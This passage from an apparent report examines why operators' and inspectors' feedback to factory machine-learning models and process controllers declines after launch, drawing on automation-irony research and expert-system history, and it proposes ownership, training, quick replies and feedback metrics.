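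Operators are often right about the immediate problem. The controller may lack a limit that matters to them, or may still be set up for a business goal that has since changed. In the example, the first operator knew that the column was unstable at 110 degrees and tightened the limit. But the control system stored only the number 108, without the reason, and no data expert heard about it, so the correction never reached the model.

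### Corrections without results or credit

People who correct a machine-learning model have further reasons to stop. Lowering a temperature limit has a visible effect within minutes, but an inspector who records a false alarm on the camera line will see the same false alarm the next day. If the model is updated every 20 days, a correction takes effect after ten days on average, or longer if testing takes time. In ten days the model produces another 700 false alarms. An inspector who never hears what happened to earlier corrections could reasonably conclude that nobody uses them.

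Inspectors may also get no credit for the time they spend giving feedback. If recording a reason takes 15 seconds, doing so for 150 flagged parts a day takes 37.5 minutes. A supervisor who counts only inspected parts will rate an inspector who skips the reasons as faster. The benefits of the feedback come weeks later and are shared by the whole plant.

Both explanations are plausible, but evidence from APC only partly supports them. A 2006 Oil & Gas Journal article reports that operators keep using a controller as long as it makes operation smoother and their own work no harder, and that they probably won't use one that causes too much extra work. This is a consultant's observation about controllers, and nobody has shown that it applies equally to labelling.

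### Loss of skill

Someone who no longer does a task may also become worse at judging it. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation*, which is about process plants where operators watch an automatic system and take over when it fails.

Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert operator who has only watched the automation for years may have become a beginner again. Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new output level with few actions, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. The operator also has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people develop and retain it by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

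Watching an automated process doesn't keep people in practice. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

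Some operators resist automatic control. At one plant Bainbridge knew, operators on the night shift would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless a manager was there. Bainbridge connects this with skill and status, since a job that consists only of monitoring is boring but carries responsibility. Boder has also met operators who prefer to run the unit themselves. Switching to manual loses some optimisation, but it also lets operators stay in practice.

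*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on earlier research rather than an experiment, and later evidence partly supports it. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments.

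In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to find growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison is observational, so something else that changed during those months may explain the drop. But if the doctors did lose skill, inspectors who use a model could too, and their labels could get worse for that reason as well as from relying too much on the model's verdict.

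### What happened to early expert systems

Companies began using expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, in the early 1980s. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used a telephone survey to locate a subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992, about a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

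That is better evidence than any of the APC percentages, because Gill started from a list made in advance and tried to trace the systems on it. It may still be somewhat too favourable, since a forgotten system whose developers had all left would have been harder to find by telephone.

If a third survive for five years, about 20% of those remaining disappear each year. Shook's four paths imply a faster loss, about 30% a year over three years. The two kinds of software are too different for an exact comparison, but both records suggest that disuse within a few years is common.

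Most of the short-lived systems Gill studied had not failed technically or economically. The most significant causes of their decline seemed to be that users didn't accept them, companies couldn't keep the developers, the change from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted. These systems were not fitted to plant data, so the kind of model drift that affects soft sensors can't be the whole explanation for such declines.

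### Recent models in factories

The factory studies described earlier can't show whether the same thing happens, because none of them follows the same people's feedback over several years. Most lasted hours or were pilots. Gu and colleagues' system has run for about three years, but they give only a single figure for operators' rejections, not a trend.

A useful study would count corrections every month on the same lines, from launch until at least two years after the project team has left. It would also need an independent count of the model's errors. Plants with a feedback button probably have much of this data already.

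### A named owner with enough hours

The standard advice is to put one person in charge of the model after launch. Dhaliwal argues in *Making APC Work* that adding this to a job description isn't enough, because engineers responsible for advanced process control (APC) typically also look after alarms, other controllers and process troubleshooting, and APC takes up 15 to 20% of their work. Dhaliwal is a consultant writing from experience and gives no data.

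In *APC2*, Coker (2012), who worked on APC at BP's Texas City refinery, estimates that yearly maintenance takes the owner 15 to 20% of the original project's effort. The figure depends mostly on how often and how much the unit changes. Dhaliwal's similar percentage is a share of one engineer's time, not of project effort. A project that took two person-years therefore needs 0.3 to 0.4 person-years of upkeep annually, while Dhaliwal's engineer has only 0.15 to 0.2 to spare and may have several controllers to look after.

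Ford recommends contracting outside specialists for maintenance and using in-house engineers to guide operators and set targets. Ford's employer sells such maintenance services, but a contract does at least guarantee time for the work. It doesn't help the night operator who wants to know why the column is unstable, so the plant would still need someone on staff whom operators know and can call.

### Training that follows the roster

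Boder advises the engineer to keep a list of every operator and shift and to train the operators at the control panel, ideally with a day in the classroom as well. A plant should keep using that list after launch, because the people Boder describes, such as an outside operator covering for a colleague, can turn up at any time. Practice matters more than classroom teaching, since Bainbridge warns that people who learn theory without suitable exercises will probably not understand much of it or remember it.

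Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that is impractical. Inspectors would get the same kind of practice by judging some parts before seeing the model's result.

### Reports and replies

Controllers with clearly documented benefits are more likely to get maintenance money, according to the 2006 article in Oil & Gas Journal, and Dhaliwal suggests reviewing the benefits every quarter, not only after installation. The reports people need depend on their role. According to the 2008 article in Oil & Gas Journal, operators need to know what the controller is doing and why, while shift supervisors need to know how often operators have to intervene. Both articles list uptime among the plant manager's concerns, but a manager who sees only uptime could miss a controller that is running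 within limits too tight for it to make any adjustments.

Inspectors can get replies to their feedback much sooner than a model update. A data expert could tell them within a day that the next version will include a correction, or that the model is right because the defect catalogue counts the mark as a scratch. Replying to 70 reports of false alarms one by one would be too much work, but the false alarms might have only five causes, and a short note about each cause on the inspectors' screen would be enough.

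The same idea could stop limits from tightening permanently. When an operator changes a limit, the software could require a short reason and show it with the change to the next shift, which would either confirm the change or restore the old limit. Boder describes a stricter policy in which operators can switch the controller on and off but can change only essential limits. They then can't disable it gradually, and if they switch it off, engineers have to deal with the real problem. Few sites use this policy, and it takes away some of good operators' freedom to improve the process.

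### Whether these remedies work

Each of these remedies is supported by a sensible argument but very little evidence. Shook's best-performing 10% had support and monitoring, but a company that pays for monitoring probably also has more engineers and more interested managers, which could also explain the better performance.

AIChE's *Support Practices for Advanced Process Control Part 1* (2010) describes a survey meant to relate ethylene plants' support practices to how effective their APC seemed. The senior engineer who maintained each plant's controllers was to answer the questions about both. An engineer who works hard at support may well rate the results more favorably, so even a strong correlation would be weak evidence that support makes APC more effective.

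A company with ten similar production lines could test whether quick replies keep people involved by introducing them on five lines, chosen at random, and on the other five a year later. With so few lines, comparing the two groups over the first year would clearly show only a large effect.

### Measuring the feedback itself

A plant that monitors its models' accuracy can monitor people's feedback in the same way. These measures need little more than the logs that a plant should be keeping anyway:

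| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Corrections or overrides per shift | One shift stops while the others continue |
| Share of operators who gave feedback this month | Nearly all of it comes from two people |
| Share of overrides with a reason | It falls towards zero |
| Age of the newest labels for each product | They predate the last change of supplier, tool or standard |
| Share of corrections that reached a released model | Most never arrive |
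| Share of settings the controller is free to move | It falls while uptime stays high |

The share of corrections that reach a model is the most neglected of these, and it tests the data expert as much as the operators. Suppose inspectors record 1,400 false alarms in 20 days. A second inspector confirms 1,260, of which 900 have a usable image, and 600 end up in the training data of the version that the plant releases. The share is 43%. The biggest losses come after confirmation, so asking inspectors for more corrections would be the wrong response. (The data expert may have left out 300 near-duplicates for good reasons, in which case the inspectors should hear that.)

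None of these measures should become a target. If a supervisor demands ten corrections per shift, workers will submit ten, but those corrections will be about as informative as the log entries in Bainbridge's example.

### When less feedback is right

Feedback can fall without anything being wrong. If the process is stable and the model is good, operators have little to correct, and asking them for more labels takes time away from production. A controller that nobody has overridden for a month might be working well. Old labels are also fine as long as nothing has changed since people recorded them.

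The difficulty is that success and neglect can produce the same count. Suppose inspectors on the camera line recorded 63 false alarms a day at launch and record 36 a year later:

| | At launch | A year later, better model | A year later, less feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| False alarms recorded | 63 | 36 | 36 |
| Share recorded | 90% | 90% | 51% |

The last two columns differ in the share of false alarms that inspectors record, which can't be seen from the number of recorded corrections alone. To estimate this share, a second inspector rechecks 20 randomly chosen flagged parts a day without seeing the first inspector's verdict, at a cost of 40 euros a day. In 20 working days, this finds well over 100 false alarms, easily enough to tell 90% from 51%. The recheck has to include parts that the first inspector scrapped, because an inspector who has started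 to accept all the model's verdicts also records fewer false alarms.

This recheck covers only flagged parts, so the plant still needs the audit sample and test parts to find missed defects.

For a controller, the equivalent check is whether it still has room to act. Operators who rarely override it are probably content for good reason if it is free to move its settings and its predictions are accurate, but if most of the settings are fixed, the plant may be in the same situation as Boder's refinery. If it isn't clear whether a tight limit is still necessary, the engineer and the operators can agree to widen it for a few days, with someone watching, and see how the process and the controller's benefit change.

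A plant that finds its process stable can reduce routine labelling but should not stop it. When a new supplier's steel arrives, the plant will need inspectors who can still judge a part without the model and who know whom to tell about a problem. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which people rarely have to correct, may need the greatest investment in training operators.
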